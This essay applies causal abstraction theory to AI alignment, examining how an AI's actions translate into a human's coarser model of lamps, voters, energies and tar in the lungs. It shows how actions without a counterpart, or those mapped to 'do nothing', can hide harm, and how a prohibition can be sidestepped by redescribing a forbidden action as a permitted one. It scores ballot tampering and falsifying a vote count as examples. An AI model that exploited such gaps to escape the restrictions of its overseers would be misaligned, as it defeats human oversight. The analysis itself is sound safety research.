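# AI actions that have no counterpart in a human's model of the world, under causal abstraction

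## Two causal models of one world and the map between them

Causal abstraction is the part of causal theory that deals with describing one system at two levels of detail. A physicist can model a litre of gas by the motions of its roughly 10²² molecules or by its temperature and pressure, and a neuroscientist can model a brain neuron by neuron or by the average activity of its regions. Either description can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed the system, and the theory defines when the predictions at the two levels agree. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) proposed the definition from which much later work starts. Researchers have since applied the idea to climate data and, increasingly, to neural networks, where the fine level is the network itself and the coarse level is a human-readable account of it.

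The same mathematics applies to a problem about human values. An AI may come to model the world in finer detail than people do, but people state what they want, such as a warm house or a patient who recovers, in terms of their own coarser model. Acting on those wishes requires translating them into the AI's model. A single agent faces a similar task in what AI theorists call an ontological crisis, when it outgrows the model its goals refer to. The translation must cover actions as well as states of the world, and it is usually incomplete for actions because some of what the AI can do corresponds to nothing in the human's model.

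### Variables, contexts and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the other variables and outside factors. Take a flat with two rooms and a hall between them. X1 and X2 stand for the lamps in the two rooms, and X3 for a lamp in the hall that shines into both. Each variable is 1 when its lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The equations are X1 = U1, X2 = U2 and X3 = U3, where each U stands for how someone last left that lamp's switch. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) studies this model with bare variables in place of lamps. A *context* is a choice of values for the outside factors. In the context (0, 0, 1), only the hall lamp is on.

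An *intervention* sets some variables to chosen values and cuts them off from their usual causes. Switching on the first lamp is the intervention X1←1, which replaces the equation X1 = U1 with X1 = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Rubenstein and colleagues give a small example with two light bulbs, B1 and B2, and a variable L for light in a room with a window. L is 1 if either bulb is on or light comes from elsewhere. Taking out the first bulb is the intervention B1←0, and whether the room then goes dark depends on the second bulb and the window. The *empty intervention*, written ∅, sets no variables and leaves the model unchanged.

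One can write down far more interventions than anyone can carry out. In Rubenstein and colleagues' bulb example, nobody can reach the light switch and the window has no curtains, so the only options are to remove one bulb, remove the other, remove both, or leave the room alone. B1←1 is a valid formula but not an available action. The theory likewise treats an AI's actions as interventions on the variables the AI controls. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) does this explicitly for a learning agent that chooses repeatedly from a finite list of actions. Each action is an intervention on a causal model, and one variable of the model is the reward. If an AI controlled the two room lamps and had no access to the hall, nobody would need to work out what X3←0 means to a human.

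The definitions of abstraction give each model a set of *allowed interventions*. Beckers and Halpern describe these as the interventions the modeller cares about for one reason or another, for example because the variables are under our control. Formally, the set only specifies the interventions on which the two models must agree. The AI's options depend instead on what it can do in the world, so removing an intervention from the set leaves those options unchanged.

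Treating an action as an intervention also raises a philosophical worry. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) point out that an action is something one does in the world, while an intervention is a mathematical operation, so someone has to specify which actions correspond to which interventions. In their example dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts what Omar will observe if he sets B to 5. His first two attempts give other results, and she says that neither was the intervention she meant. The third matches her prediction, and she takes it as confirmation. Jørgensen et al. prove that if actions are matched to interventions by Sofia's rule, every model that fits the passively observed data also passes every experimental test, so no experiment can refute it. Their own framework allows an action to correspond to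 no intervention.

One objection to causal abstraction is that it leads to a regress. We can use a map from fine interventions to coarse ones to work out what an action means at the coarse level only if we already know which fine intervention the action is. To know that, we would presumably need a still finer model, and so on. The regress stops in artificial neural networks, where the activations are themselves the variables of the model. For an AI that plans, a natural place to stop is the AI's own model, since the AI chooses among interventions on that model. Stopping there is a stipulation, and it ignores the possibility that the AI is wrong about what its own actions do.

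### The two maps and the consistency condition

Suppose that the people in the flat care about light and have never thought about lamps. Their model has two variables, Y1 for "the first room is lit" and Y2 for "the second room is lit", each with an outside factor of its own. The *AI's model* is the one with three lamps and the *human's model* the one with two rooms. Between them runs the *state map* τ, which gives each state of the AI's model its description in the human's:

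τ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 or x3, x2 or x3)

A room is lit if its own lamp or the hall lamp is on. The function τ maps the eight states of the three lamps to four states of the two rooms, so it loses information, as it should. Beckers and Halpern require τ to be surjective, so every state in the human's model describes at least one state in the AI's. Otherwise the supposedly coarse model could contain possibilities that the fine one lacks.

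The *intervention map* ω translates interventions from the fine level to the coarse level, as τ does for states. Switching on the first room's lamp becomes "make the first room lit", or Y1←1, and switching on the hall lamp becomes "make both rooms lit". Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write ω as a partial map, which may have no value for some fine-level interventions. They contrast it with abstractions that map every coarse intervention to something at the fine level. A request stated in a person's own terms can always be carried out in some way in the AI's terms, and usually in many, but an action described in the AI's terms may have no counterpart in the person's.

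In the 2017 definition, called *exact transformation*, the modeller chooses both the intervention map ω and the allowed interventions. Beckers and Halpern thought this left too much freedom, so in their *τ-abstraction* the state map determines ω. Under this definition, an intervention has a counterpart only if the human-level states it leaves possible are exactly those that some human-level intervention leaves possible. The modeller may still restrict the allowed interventions. According to Lorenz and Tull, there is no consensus yet on which of the many related definitions suits which situation.

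All of them share one central requirement. Write M_L(u, i) for the state that results in the AI's model from context u and intervention i, write M_H for the same thing in the human's model, and let τ_U translate contexts. The *consistency condition* is that, for every context u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

The equation requires that intervening in the AI's model and then translating the result give the same answer as translating first and then intervening in the human's model. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, picture this as two routes from the bottom left corner of a square to the top right. Lorenz and Tull call the equation "the fundamental rule of abstraction", and it also appears in current work on learning abstractions from data, such as *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026).

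On an evening when only the hall lamp is on, both rooms are lit, so τ_U maps the context (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1). The AI then switches on the first room's lamp. The first route leaves the lamps at (1, 0, 1), which τ maps to (1, 1). The second route sets the first room to lit when both rooms are already lit, which also gives (1, 1).

Requiring agreement "for every context" is stricter than comparing probability distributions over outcomes, as Rubenstein and colleagues do. Beckers and Halpern show that a convenient choice of distribution can hide almost any disagreement between two models. In their most extreme case, they take two unrelated models, give each a single context with probability 1, and allow only the empty intervention. Each model then counts as an exact transformation of the other. Checking each context separately, as *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*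 (2026) also does, removes only part of the problem. The short list of allowed interventions is still a problem, because the condition gets weaker as the modeller allows fewer interventions.

The condition also has to be about interventions, because two models can agree on every observation and still disagree about the effects of an action. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an invented example of a cancer drug that patients take in two doses a month apart. The fine model has a variable for each dose, one for recovery and one for whether the patient is rich. The coarse model keeps only "treated", meaning that the patient took both doses, and "recovered". The two models agree on everything one could observe without intervening, including that about 85% of the patients who took both doses recovered. But the drug works only for the rich, who have better food and care,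 and the rich are also more likely to take both doses. If somebody made every patient take both, the fine model predicts that 50% would recover, while the coarse model still predicts 85%.

### Two ways to carry a utility function across

Let the utility function U assign a number to every state of the human's model. Suppose the AI is considering intervention i in context u. We can use U to evaluate i in two obvious ways.

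*Valuing by action* gives the AI's action the value that the human's model assigns to its counterpart:

U(M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

One first translates the action i into its counterpart in the human's model, ω(i), and then uses that model to predict the outcome. This gives a number only if ω(i) exists.

*Valuing by outcome* lets the AI's model make the prediction and brings in the human's terms only at the end:

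U(τ(M_L(u, i)))

The definitions take τ to cover every state of the AI's model, so this number always exists. But a map designed with ordinary states in mind may not give sensible descriptions of extraordinary ones.

The two values are equal for every allowed intervention. The consistency condition states that two human-level states are equal, so applying U to both gives equal values. This holds in every context, so the averages are also equal, whatever probabilities one assigns to the contexts. The condition does not cover interventions outside the allowed set, so the proof does not apply to them.

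The drug example shows what happens when consistency fails. A policy's score is the share of patients who recover. Making everybody take both doses scores 0.85 when valued by action and 0.50 when valued by outcome. If the fine model is right, the recovery rate in the hospital would be 0.50. Making everybody take just the first dose has no counterpart in the coarse model, which has no variable for a single dose, so this policy has no value by action. It can still be valued by outcome using the fine model. Under this policy, 80% of rich patients go on to take the second dose, and rich patients overall recover at a rate of 74%. Poor patients recover at a rate of 10% whatever they take. With equal numbers of rich and poor patients, the value by outcome is 0.42.

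Exact consistency is rare in practice, and several authors have proposed ways to measure the shortfall. Beckers and colleagues take the worst case, over all contexts and all allowed interventions, of the distance between the end points of the two routes. Zennaro and colleagues prove that the expected reward of an action at the fine level differs from that of its counterpart by at most the sum of two terms, one measuring the failure of consistency and the other measuring how much the translation distorts the rewards. The second term arises because each of their models has its own reward variable, and they find that even under an exact abstraction the best action at the fine level can map to an inferior one at the coarse level. Using a single U, defined on the human's states, for both valuations removes this particular problem.

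Each of these measures covers only the interventions that go into it. Zennaro and colleagues assume that every relevant intervention has a counterpart. In the measure Beckers and colleagues propose, an action outside the allowed set adds nothing to the error, so a human's model can have zero error and still be badly wrong about something the AI can do.

Valuing by outcome can be no better than τ. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. When we set a room to 70°F, we don't have in mind a room with one corner superheated and the rest frozen so that the average is 70°F. But if τ records only the average, that arrangement counts as a room at 70°F. The intervention that produces it then has a counterpart, and if it also meets the consistency condition, as it may well do, both ways of valuing give it the full value of a room at 70°F. Beckers and colleagues deal with such cases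 by weighting each low-level way of carrying out a request by its probability. This is reasonable for heaters, since a heater with a fan is very likely to spread heat evenly. But an AI that deliberately picks among the ways of producing 70°F isn't choosing at random according to those probabilities, so the weights would be of little use in predicting which one it picks.

### Three ways to lack a usable counterpart

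An AI's action can fail to have a usable counterpart in three ways, and the flat contains all of them.

- The intervention map may be undefined for the action, as it is for switching off the first room's lamp: with that lamp off, the first room can be lit only if the second is lit too, and no setting of Y1 and Y2 expresses such a dependence.
- The map may return the empty intervention although the action changes something, as it does for switching off the hall lamp, which leaves every combination of lit and dark rooms possible and so fixes nothing that the human's model can record.
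- The modeller may have excluded the action from the allowed interventions, as happens below to switching off the hall lamp and the first room's lamp together, although that action does have a counterpart, "make the first room dark".

(Beckers and Halpern list only the switching off of both room lamps at once as undefined, but by their own rule either lamp alone is undefined as well.)

The exclusion in the last case is necessary if we want to keep the empty intervention. When nothing is done, the condition requires τ_U to describe each context by which rooms are lit in it. If only the hall lamp is on at first, switching off both that lamp and the first room's lamp darkens both rooms, but in the human's model only the first room goes dark. The condition therefore fails, and it also fails for switching off the hall lamp alone. The remaining interventions are doing nothing, switching on any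 of the lamps, and setting all three at once. For these interventions, the human's model is an exact abstraction of the AI's.

The table gives the two values of each of five actions on the evening when only the hall lamp is on. U is the number of lit rooms.

| Action of the AI | Counterpart | Allowed? | Value by action | Value by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | ∅ | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Switch on the first room's lamp | Y1←1 | yes | 2 | 2 |
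| Hold the first room's lamp off | undefined | no | none | 2 |
| Switch off the hall lamp | ∅ | no | 2 | 0 |
| Switch off the hall lamp and hold the first room's lamp off | Y1←0 | no | 1 | 0 |

The fourth row is the most worrying. An undefined value is easy to detect, and a designer could have the AI stop when it meets one. In this row, valuing by action gives an ordinary number, the same as for doing nothing, even though the flat goes dark. The third row looks harmless only because of the evening we picked. If the first room's lamp had been the only one on, switching it off would have left both rooms dark, and the value by outcome would have been 0.

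The modeller partly decides which actions fall outside the list. Beckers and Halpern repair this example in the opposite way, by allowing only interventions that hold the hall lamp off. The two models then agree again. Switching off the hall lamp is now allowed, but the empty intervention is not, so the guarantee no longer covers an AI that does nothing. In either repair, much as Sofia did with Omar's failed attempts, the modeller keeps the cases where the human's model is right and sets the others aside. This is a sound way to state where a model is reliable, and Beckers and Halpern use it only for that. It becomes hazardous when the AI can still bring about the cases that were set aside.

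The rest of the discussion is about three questions. What do the formal definitions imply about actions that have no usable counterpart in the human's model? What value do such actions receive when human values are transferred to the AI's model? And are the AI's most dangerous options among them, as the hall lamp might suggest?

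## Changing one vote when the human model counts only group totals

An example with three lamps is too small to show whether missing counterparts are rare or normal. Beckers and Halpern also give a larger example, in which 99 people vote on a proposition. The campaign for the proposition can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. In the AI's model, X1 to X99 are the votes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A1 and A2 indicate which advertisements run, and T is the number of yes votes. For each voter, an outside factor determines how that person votes under each combination of advertisements.

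The human's model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual voters with G1, G2 and G3, the numbers of yes votes in three groups of 33. The groups might be older wealthy people, soccer moms and young singles. The model also replaces T with T′, which is 1 if the proposition passes and 0 if it fails. The state map τ adds up the votes within each group and, in the version that Lorenz and Tull work out, sets T′ to 1 when T exceeds 49. The grouping suits a campaign because members of the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities.

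Suppose the AI can make voter 3 vote yes (the intervention X3←1). Beckers and Halpern say it is unclear what this should correspond to in the human's model, and that it is critical not to allow such interventions. But their own rule for deriving ω gives a definite answer.

### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

Take an intervention X←x on the AI's model and collect all the states in which the variables X have the values x. Translate every one of them with τ. Then look for a human-level intervention Y←y such that the translated states are exactly the human-level states in which Y has the value y. If there is one, it is the counterpart. Writing Rst(x) for the set of states that agree with x, the rule is

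ω(X←x) = Y←y if τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y)

At most one human-level intervention can match X←x, because different human-level interventions leave different sets of states possible. If none matches, ω is undefined for X←x. The collection includes states that the equations never produce, such as T = 5 when 60 people have voted yes. The rule therefore depends only on what an intervention holds fixed, so anyone who knows τ can work out ω without knowing the equations.

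Running the first advertisement, A1←1, is its own counterpart, because the states with A1 = 1 translate into exactly the human-level states with A1 = 1. Suppose instead that an action sets all 33 votes of the first group, say 20 to yes and 13 to no. The resulting states translate into the human-level states in which G1 is 20 and everything else can take any value, so the action's counterpart is G1←20.

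The intervention X3←1 leaves the other 32 votes in the group free, so the group's total, G1, can be anything from 1 to 33. A human-level intervention either leaves G1 alone, which allows any value from 0 to 33, or fixes it at a single value. Neither allows exactly the values from 1 to 33, so changing one vote has no counterpart in the human model.

The 2017 definition lets the modeller choose which human-level intervention corresponds to X3←1, but no choice works if the consistency condition must hold in every context. If ω maps X3←1 to G1←17, the condition fails unless exactly 16 of the other 32 members vote yes. If ω maps it to the empty intervention, the condition fails whenever voter 3 was going to vote no. Also setting an advertisement or the result does not help, because the group's total is still one too low in contexts where those variables already have the chosen values and voter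 3 was going to vote no.

These human-level interventions cannot match X3←1 in every context because they can only set a variable to a constant. Lorenz and Tull also allow interventions that replace a variable's equation, and in their version of the example the outside factor for G1 is the list of the 33 voters' own factors. One could therefore replace the equation for G1 with one that always counts voter 3 as a yes, and the result would match X3←1 in every context. But this intervention is only nominally human-level, because people who think in group totals do not know who voter 3 is, and stating the new equation requires the detail that their model leaves out.

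### Counting the interventions that have a counterpart

Within one group, the AI's model lets each of the 33 votes be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1. That makes 3³³ interventions, or about 5.6 quadrillion. Suppose an intervention fixes k of the votes, s of them to yes. The group's total can then run from s to s + 33 − k, which is 34 − k different values. A human-level intervention allows either 34 values or one, so k has to be 0 or 33. One intervention fixes no votes, and 2³³ interventions fix them all. The share with a counterpart is

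(2³³ + 1) / 3³³ ≈ 0.0000015

or about 1.5 in a million. For interventions on the votes of all three groups, the share is the cube of this, less than 4 in a billion billion.

Beckers and colleagues write that the point of an abstraction is often to exclude rare low-level boundary cases, such as a gas that is out of equilibrium. In the election, the human's model excludes nearly all low-level interventions. Beckers and colleagues call these partial interventions on a high-level variable, because the AI can change part of something that the human's model treats as a unit. Merging a variable's values does not by itself leave interventions without a counterpart. T has 100 possible values and T′ has two, yet every setting of T has a counterpart. Similarly, Zennaro and colleagues describe a treatment with three dosages that a coarser model reduces to treated or untreated, and each dosage has a counterpart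 there. Xia and Bareinboim's claim that any nontrivial abstraction leaves some low-level interventions without an equivalent holds for a model that adds up votes. As a general claim it is slightly too strong, since a model that only merges the values of single variables need not leave any out.

The fraction of 1.5 in a million is little guide to risk unless one knows what the AI can change. If the AI can act only through the two advertisements, the fraction is no cause for worry. The AI can leave each advertisement alone, force it to run or stop it from running, which gives nine interventions, and all nine have counterparts. An AI that can alter one ballot of its choice has 198 ways of setting a single vote, and none of them has a counterpart. What an AI can change may also grow while its job stays the same. For example, an AI that places advertisements may learn to show one to a single household,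 which "run the first advertisement" does not describe.

### What the list of allowed interventions does

The rule for ω is one part of the definition of τ-abstraction. The human's model is a τ-abstraction of the AI's model if three conditions hold. First, τ is surjective. Second, some surjective translation of contexts makes the consistency condition hold for every context and every allowed intervention. Third, the interventions allowed on the human's model are exactly the counterparts of those allowed on the AI's. The election meets these conditions when the advertisements are the only allowed interventions. It still meets them if interventions on whole groups and on T are added, and it is then also a constructive abstraction, in which each human-level variable summarises its own separate group of AI-level variables. The intervention X3←1 cannot be added because it has no counterpart.

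Beckers and colleagues write that the sets of allowed interventions leave out interventions that are infeasible or of no interest, and also serve to "retain only those that can actually be abstracted". The sets don't record why an intervention was left out. This matters because an infeasible action is no danger to anyone, while a person relying on the human's model would want to hear about an action that the model cannot express.

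Later work often builds the exclusion into the set-up. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) defines consistency over a chosen set of human-level interventions and, for each, intervenes on all the fine-level variables that belong to it. An intervention on G1 therefore acts on all 33 votes together, never on voter 3's alone. Xia and Bareinboim allow an intervention only if it covers whole groups of variables. They prove that every human-level intervention can still be carried out in this way, so they call it inconsequential to omit the few other interventions for which ω happens to exist. They are right about a person who uses the coarse model to predict the effects of coarse choices, because the model can answer every question such a person can ask. Their argument does not extend to an AI whose choices begin at the fine level.

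A short list of allowed interventions also gives a weak guarantee, as the pair of unrelated models showed. Beckers and Halpern give a subtler case with two variables, which can again be pictured as lamps. In one flat the second lamp is wired to copy the first, and in the other each lamp has its own switch. The wired flat allows only interventions on the first lamp, and the other flat allows only interventions that set both lamps alike. τ leaves every state as it is, and ω pairs "first lamp on" with "both lamps on". Each model is then a transformation of the other, even if one checks every context, although neither is a coarser description of the other.

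Beckers and Halpern object that if τ changes nothing, ω should change nothing either, and their rule ensures this. "First lamp on" must now correspond to "first lamp on", after which the second lamp follows in the wired flat and stays as it was in the other. This removes the false match, but the rule does not protect against a badly chosen list of allowed interventions. If the list contains only interventions that set every variable at once, any two models with the same variables and the same number of contexts are τ-abstractions of each other, because the equations no longer affect the outcome once every variable is fixed.

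The election example has the same weakness when only interventions on the advertisements are allowed. In a second version of the human's model, the advertisements and the voters' outside factors decide the result directly, and the group totals have no influence on it. Whatever advertisements run, this model gives the same totals and the same result as the original, so it is a τ-abstraction too. Yet it wrongly predicts that making the whole first group vote yes would never change the result, and a test that varies only the advertisements cannot expose the mistake. Lorenz and Tull make the general point that an abstraction is only "as strong as" the sets of interventions for which it holds.

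### Forbidding actions without a counterpart

Leaving X3←1 off the list does not stop the AI from changing the vote. A designer could turn the list into a rule that allows the AI to take only actions that have a counterpart and are covered by the consistency condition.

This has real attractions. Valuing by action and valuing by outcome agree for everything the AI may still do. The check is mechanical, since within a group the AI only has to see whether it is fixing none of the votes or all of them. Nor can the AI build a forbidden action out of permitted ones: Lorenz and Tull note that in a constructive abstraction the interventions with a counterpart are closed under composition. (The reverse does happen. Thirty-three forbidden changes of single votes add up to one permitted change of a whole group.)

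The rule would stop the AI from correcting the record even if a machine had misread voter 3's ballot. Xia and Bareinboim's proof that every human-level intervention remains available helps little here. The rule is meant to keep the AI within human understanding, but under it the AI could raise the group's total from 16 to 17 only by setting all 33 votes. It could do so in 1,166,803,110 ways, which are identical in the human's model, and most of them overwrite the choices of many voters.

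A worse problem also arises outside elections. Beckers and Halpern observe that if τ is surjective, an intervention that sets every variable of the AI's model always has a counterpart. Such an intervention also always meets the consistency condition, for the reason just given. So an AI that knows the context can work out the state a forbidden action would lead to, then produce the same outcome with a permitted action by setting every variable to its value in that state. The prohibition blocks outcomes only to the extent that the AI cannot set all the variables or does not know what values the others will take.

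Even this protection is weak once the polls have closed and all the ballots are in the box. Suppose the AI then rewrites one ballot. We can describe this as setting voter 3's vote, which is forbidden, or as setting all 33 votes in the group, 32 of them to the values they already have, which is permitted. Sofia and Omar ran into the same difficulty. The prohibition needs a rule for deciding which intervention an action is, and the definitions of abstraction do not supply one.

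### Scoring the changed vote by its outcome

An action can be valued by its outcome even if it has no counterpart in the human's model. Let U be 1 if the proposition passes and 0 if it fails, and take a context in which the groups cast 16, 16 and 17 yes votes when no advertisement runs. The total is 49, so the proposition fails by one vote. Voter 3 votes no. If the AI sets this vote to yes, its own model predicts a total of 50, and τ maps the resulting state to 17, 16 and 17 yes votes with the proposition passed, so the value is 1. This is an ordinary state that any user of the human's model would understand.

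The AI will usually not know how people will vote, so it has to average over contexts. Suppose that neither advertisement runs unless the AI intervenes. Suppose also that when neither runs, each person independently votes yes with probability 50%, and that the first advertisement raises this to 60% in the first group only. The values below are the probabilities that the proposition passes.

| Action of the AI | Counterpart | Value by action | Value by outcome |
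|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | ∅ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Set voter 3's vote to yes | undefined | none | 0.54 |
| Run the first advertisement | A1←1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Set the whole first group to yes | G1←33 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Write 60 into the count | T′←1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row now has a number, which is as reliable as the others, assuming the AI's model is right. It also counts in favour of tampering with a ballot. This is because U depends only on the result and the human's model has no variable for whether people voted freely, not because the action lacks a counterpart in that model. A persuaded voter and an overwritten ballot each add one to a group's total, so a different U on the same states could not distinguish them either.

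Falsifying the count, in the last row, is the most harmful action in the table, and it has a counterpart, "make the proposition pass". It satisfies the consistency condition, and both methods give it the highest possible value. A better U would help here, because the human's model may show that the proposition passed although the group totals add up to only 49, and U could penalise the mismatch. In this example, prohibition blocks the changed ballot but allows the more harmful false count. Judging by voter 3's row, the actions without a counterpart include some small interferences, even though some of the largest interferences have one.

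Making the human's model coarser would give the single vote a counterpart, though not a useful one. Suppose people recorded only which way each group went, as they do when an election is decided by the states a candidate carries. An intervention that fixes at least 17 of a group's votes the same way decides the group. Any other intervention leaves either majority possible, so the rule returns the empty intervention. Every one of the 3³³ interventions then has a counterpart. Counting states is not contrived, although Xia and Bareinboim describe as contrived the cases in which part of a group has a counterpart. But as with switching off the hall lamp, valuing by action misses the change made by X3←1, even when the group is split 16 to 17 and voter 3's vote decides which way it goes.

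## Changing a quantity the human model leaves out

The human's model of the election leaves out individual voters but includes the totals their votes add up to. Other variables in an AI's model don't appear in the human's model, even as part of a total. For an action on such a variable, the rule that derives ω often returns the empty intervention rather than being undefined, so an action with large consequences counts as doing nothing. Beckers and Halpern give an example from elementary physics.

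### Making an object ten times heavier

An object moves in the earth's gravitational field. The AI's model has three variables, the object's velocity V, its height H and its mass M, and a separate outside factor determines each. The human's model has only the kinetic energy K and the potential energy P, again with a separate outside factor for each. The state map uses the textbook formulas:

τ(v, h, m) = (½mv², 9.81mh)

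Let speed, height and mass be positive numbers in metres per second, metres and kilograms, so that the energies are in joules. An object in state (1, 1, 1) has kinetic and potential energies (0.5, 9.81). If the AI sets the mass to 10 without changing speed or height, the energies become (5, 98.1). Swapping the load on a moving crane for a heavier one is roughly this kind of change.

The rule for ω depends on which human-level states an intervention leaves possible. A 10 kg object can have any pair of energies, given a suitable speed and height. For example, it has the original energies if it moves at 0.32 metres per second at a height of 10 centimetres. M←10 therefore excludes no state of the human's model. The only human-level intervention that excludes none is the empty one, so ω(M←10) = ∅. The same holds for any other positive mass.

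The same result holds for height and speed. Raising the object from 1 metre to 50 multiplies its potential energy by 50, to 490.5 joules. The rule still returns the empty intervention, because an object at 50 metres can have any potential energy, depending on its mass.

Suppose people worry about the load falling and U is minus the total energy. Doing nothing then has the value −10.31. Setting the mass to 10 also has the value −10.31 when valued by action, but −103.1 when valued by outcome. Setting it to 1,000 still gives −10.31 by action but gives −10,310 by outcome, so the error from valuing by action has no limit. The error arises because the rule lets speed and height vary freely, whereas the AI acts in a particular context where they keep their current values.

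### Strong abstraction and the excluded action

A modeller can hide such errors by leaving the interventions that expose them off the allowed list. Beckers and Halpern's *strong abstraction* removes that choice by adding two requirements to τ-abstraction. Every human-level intervention must be the counterpart of some AI-level intervention, and the consistency condition must hold for every AI-level intervention that has a counterpart.

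The energy model is not a strong abstraction, because the consistency condition fails. Doing nothing, setting the mass to 10 and setting it to 1,000 all have the counterpart ∅, and the human's model makes only one prediction for ∅ in any given context. Starting from (1, 1, 1), the AI's model gives the energies (0.5, 9.81), (5, 98.1) and (500, 9,810) respectively, so no translation of contexts can make the human's prediction equal to all three.

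(Beckers and Halpern say that the example fails the other requirement too, but by their own rule it does not. Setting speed and mass together fixes the kinetic energy and leaves the potential energy free, so it is a way of carrying out K←k. Setting height and mass together does the same for P, and setting all three variables fixes both energies.)

The proposed repair is to disallow interventions on the mass alone, but the final list of allowed interventions excludes more than that. It contains only the empty intervention and interventions that set velocity, height and mass all at once. The list has to be this short if it includes the empty intervention. For example, setting velocity and mass together has the counterpart K←k, but changing the mass also changes the potential energy, which K←k leaves unchanged in the human's model.

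Beckers and Halpern's repair for the flat is to hold the hall lamp off. The analogous repair here is to allow only interventions that hold the mass at one kilogram. Every human-level intervention is then available again, and the human's model is exactly right about objects of that mass. Neither repair covers a change of mass by itself.

The paper's list does include an action that, from (1, 1, 1), has the same effect as changing the mass alone. That action sets the whole state to (1, 1, 10), and its counterpart is "make the kinetic energy 5 and the potential energy 98.1". Both ways of valuing now give −103.1. As in the election, an AI that can predict an action's result can reach the same result by setting every variable. Valuing an action by its outcome amounts to redescribing it as one that sets every variable before translating it.

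Strong abstraction treats an undefined action differently from one mapped to ∅, which means doing nothing. In the flat, the rule maps switching off the hall lamp to ∅. This counts against the human's model because doing nothing gives the wrong prediction. The rule is undefined for holding the first room's lamp off, so the definition exempts that action, even though it can also darken a room. A strong abstraction therefore rules out errors like the one about the hall lamp but still allows the AI any number of unmapped actions. The election, for example, is a strong abstraction even though nobody can describe changing a single vote in its terms.

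### Tar between smoking and cancer

People more often simplify by leaving out a step in a causal chain. In *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2024) discuss a model in which smoking and air pollution deposit tar in the lungs, and the tar causes lung cancer and shortness of breath. They suppose nobody can measure the tar, which is a good reason to leave it out of the human's model.

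A chain from smoking to tar to cancer is enough to show the problem. Let S, T and C be 1 if a person smokes, has tar in the lungs and gets cancer, and 0 otherwise. The AI's equations are S = U, T = S and C = T. It is medically crude to give every smoker cancer, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The human's model links smoking to cancer directly, with S′ = U′ and C′ = S′. The state map drops the tar:

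τ(s, t, c) = (s, c)

Suppose the AI can act on the tar alone. It might clear a smoker's lungs with a drug (T←0), or run a ventilation system in a way that deposits tar in the lungs of someone who has never smoked (T←1). The states with T = 1 include all four combinations of smoking and cancer, even those that the equations never produce, such as tar without cancer. The same is true for T = 0. The derived counterpart is therefore ∅ for both actions, although one prevents a cancer and the other causes one.

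The table gives the values of several actions when U is 1 if the person does not get cancer and 0 otherwise.

| Person | Action of the AI | Counterpart | Value by action | Value by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Do nothing | ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| Smoker | Stop the smoking | S′←0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoker | Clear the tar | ∅ | 0 | 1 |
| Smoker | Stop the smoking and deposit tar | S′←0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-smoker | Deposit tar | ∅ | 1 | 0 |

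Unlike in the election example, every intervention here has a counterpart in the human's model, because the rule ignores whatever an intervention does to the tar and keeps the rest. The AI's model allows 27 interventions, since each of the three variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1. Of these, 23 satisfy the consistency condition for both smokers and non-smokers. The other four are the two that set only the tar and the two that set smoking and tar to opposite values. A designer who checked only for actions without a counterpart would miss these four.

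### Two formulations of constructive abstraction

In a constructive abstraction, each human-level variable summarises a group of the AI's variables, but some of the AI's variables may belong to no group. The human's model omits these. In the tar model, for example, smoking and cancer each form a group of one, and tar is left out.

Beckers and Halpern's 2019 definition also requires the abstraction to be strong, and the tar model fails this requirement. Setting a left-over variable always has the counterpart ∅, because τ does not depend on that variable. The consistency condition then requires that setting it never change anything the human's model records. Setting tar can change whether someone gets cancer, so it violates this condition. Yellowed fingers would be acceptable as a left-over variable, since they are an effect of smoking and cause nothing in the model.

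This result is hard to reconcile with Beckers and Halpern's claim, in the same paper, that all three examples in Rubenstein and colleagues' paper are constructive abstractions. One of those examples leaves out variables (marginalises them). Under the definition as written, that example is a constructive abstraction only if the omitted variables do not influence the ones that remain.

Lorenz and Tull define constructive abstraction in 2026 in a way that avoids the conflict, though they attribute the definition to Beckers and Halpern. For each set of human-level variables, they take the matching groups in the AI's model and require two procedures to agree:

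- set the matching groups, run the AI's model and translate the result;
- translate the settings and the context, then set the human-level variables and run the human's model.

The tar model has four cases to check: setting neither human-level variable, only smoking, only cancer, or both. Making a person smoke gives (1, 1, 1) in the AI's model. τ translates this to (1, 1), which the human's model also predicts. The models also agree in the other three cases, so the tar model is a constructive abstraction by the 2026 definition, though not by the 2019 one. The action on the tar doesn't need to be checked, because tar belongs to no group.

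Their definition of *strong* abstraction is looser in the same way. It requires the human-level list to contain every intervention that sets variables to constants, and it requires the empty interventions at the two levels to correspond. The modeller supplies both the list of AI-level interventions and the map ω. In an appendix comparing their definitions with earlier ones, Lorenz and Tull say that the AI's side is "a priori unconstrained" and that τ no longer determines ω. Their reasons are that neural networks may spread one interpretable variable over many units, and that causal models also allow interventions other than setting variables to constants. They prove that, under their definitions, every constructive abstraction with a surjective τ is also strong, so the tar model is strong too.

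Schooltink and Zennaro read the older definition in a similar way. Their restatement of constructive abstraction requires the list of human-level interventions to be complete, but not the list of AI-level ones. This looser reading also fits Beckers and Halpern's remark about leaving variables out, so they may have intended it.

The looser reading has a drawback when an AI can act on the variables that people leave out. Schooltink and Zennaro's test covers only interventions on whole matched groups. They prove that, whichever variables are dropped, some set of human-level equations passes this test, as long as the resulting human model has no causal cycles. A test of this kind can show that the human model's equations are wrong, but it can never show that leaving out a variable was a mistake.

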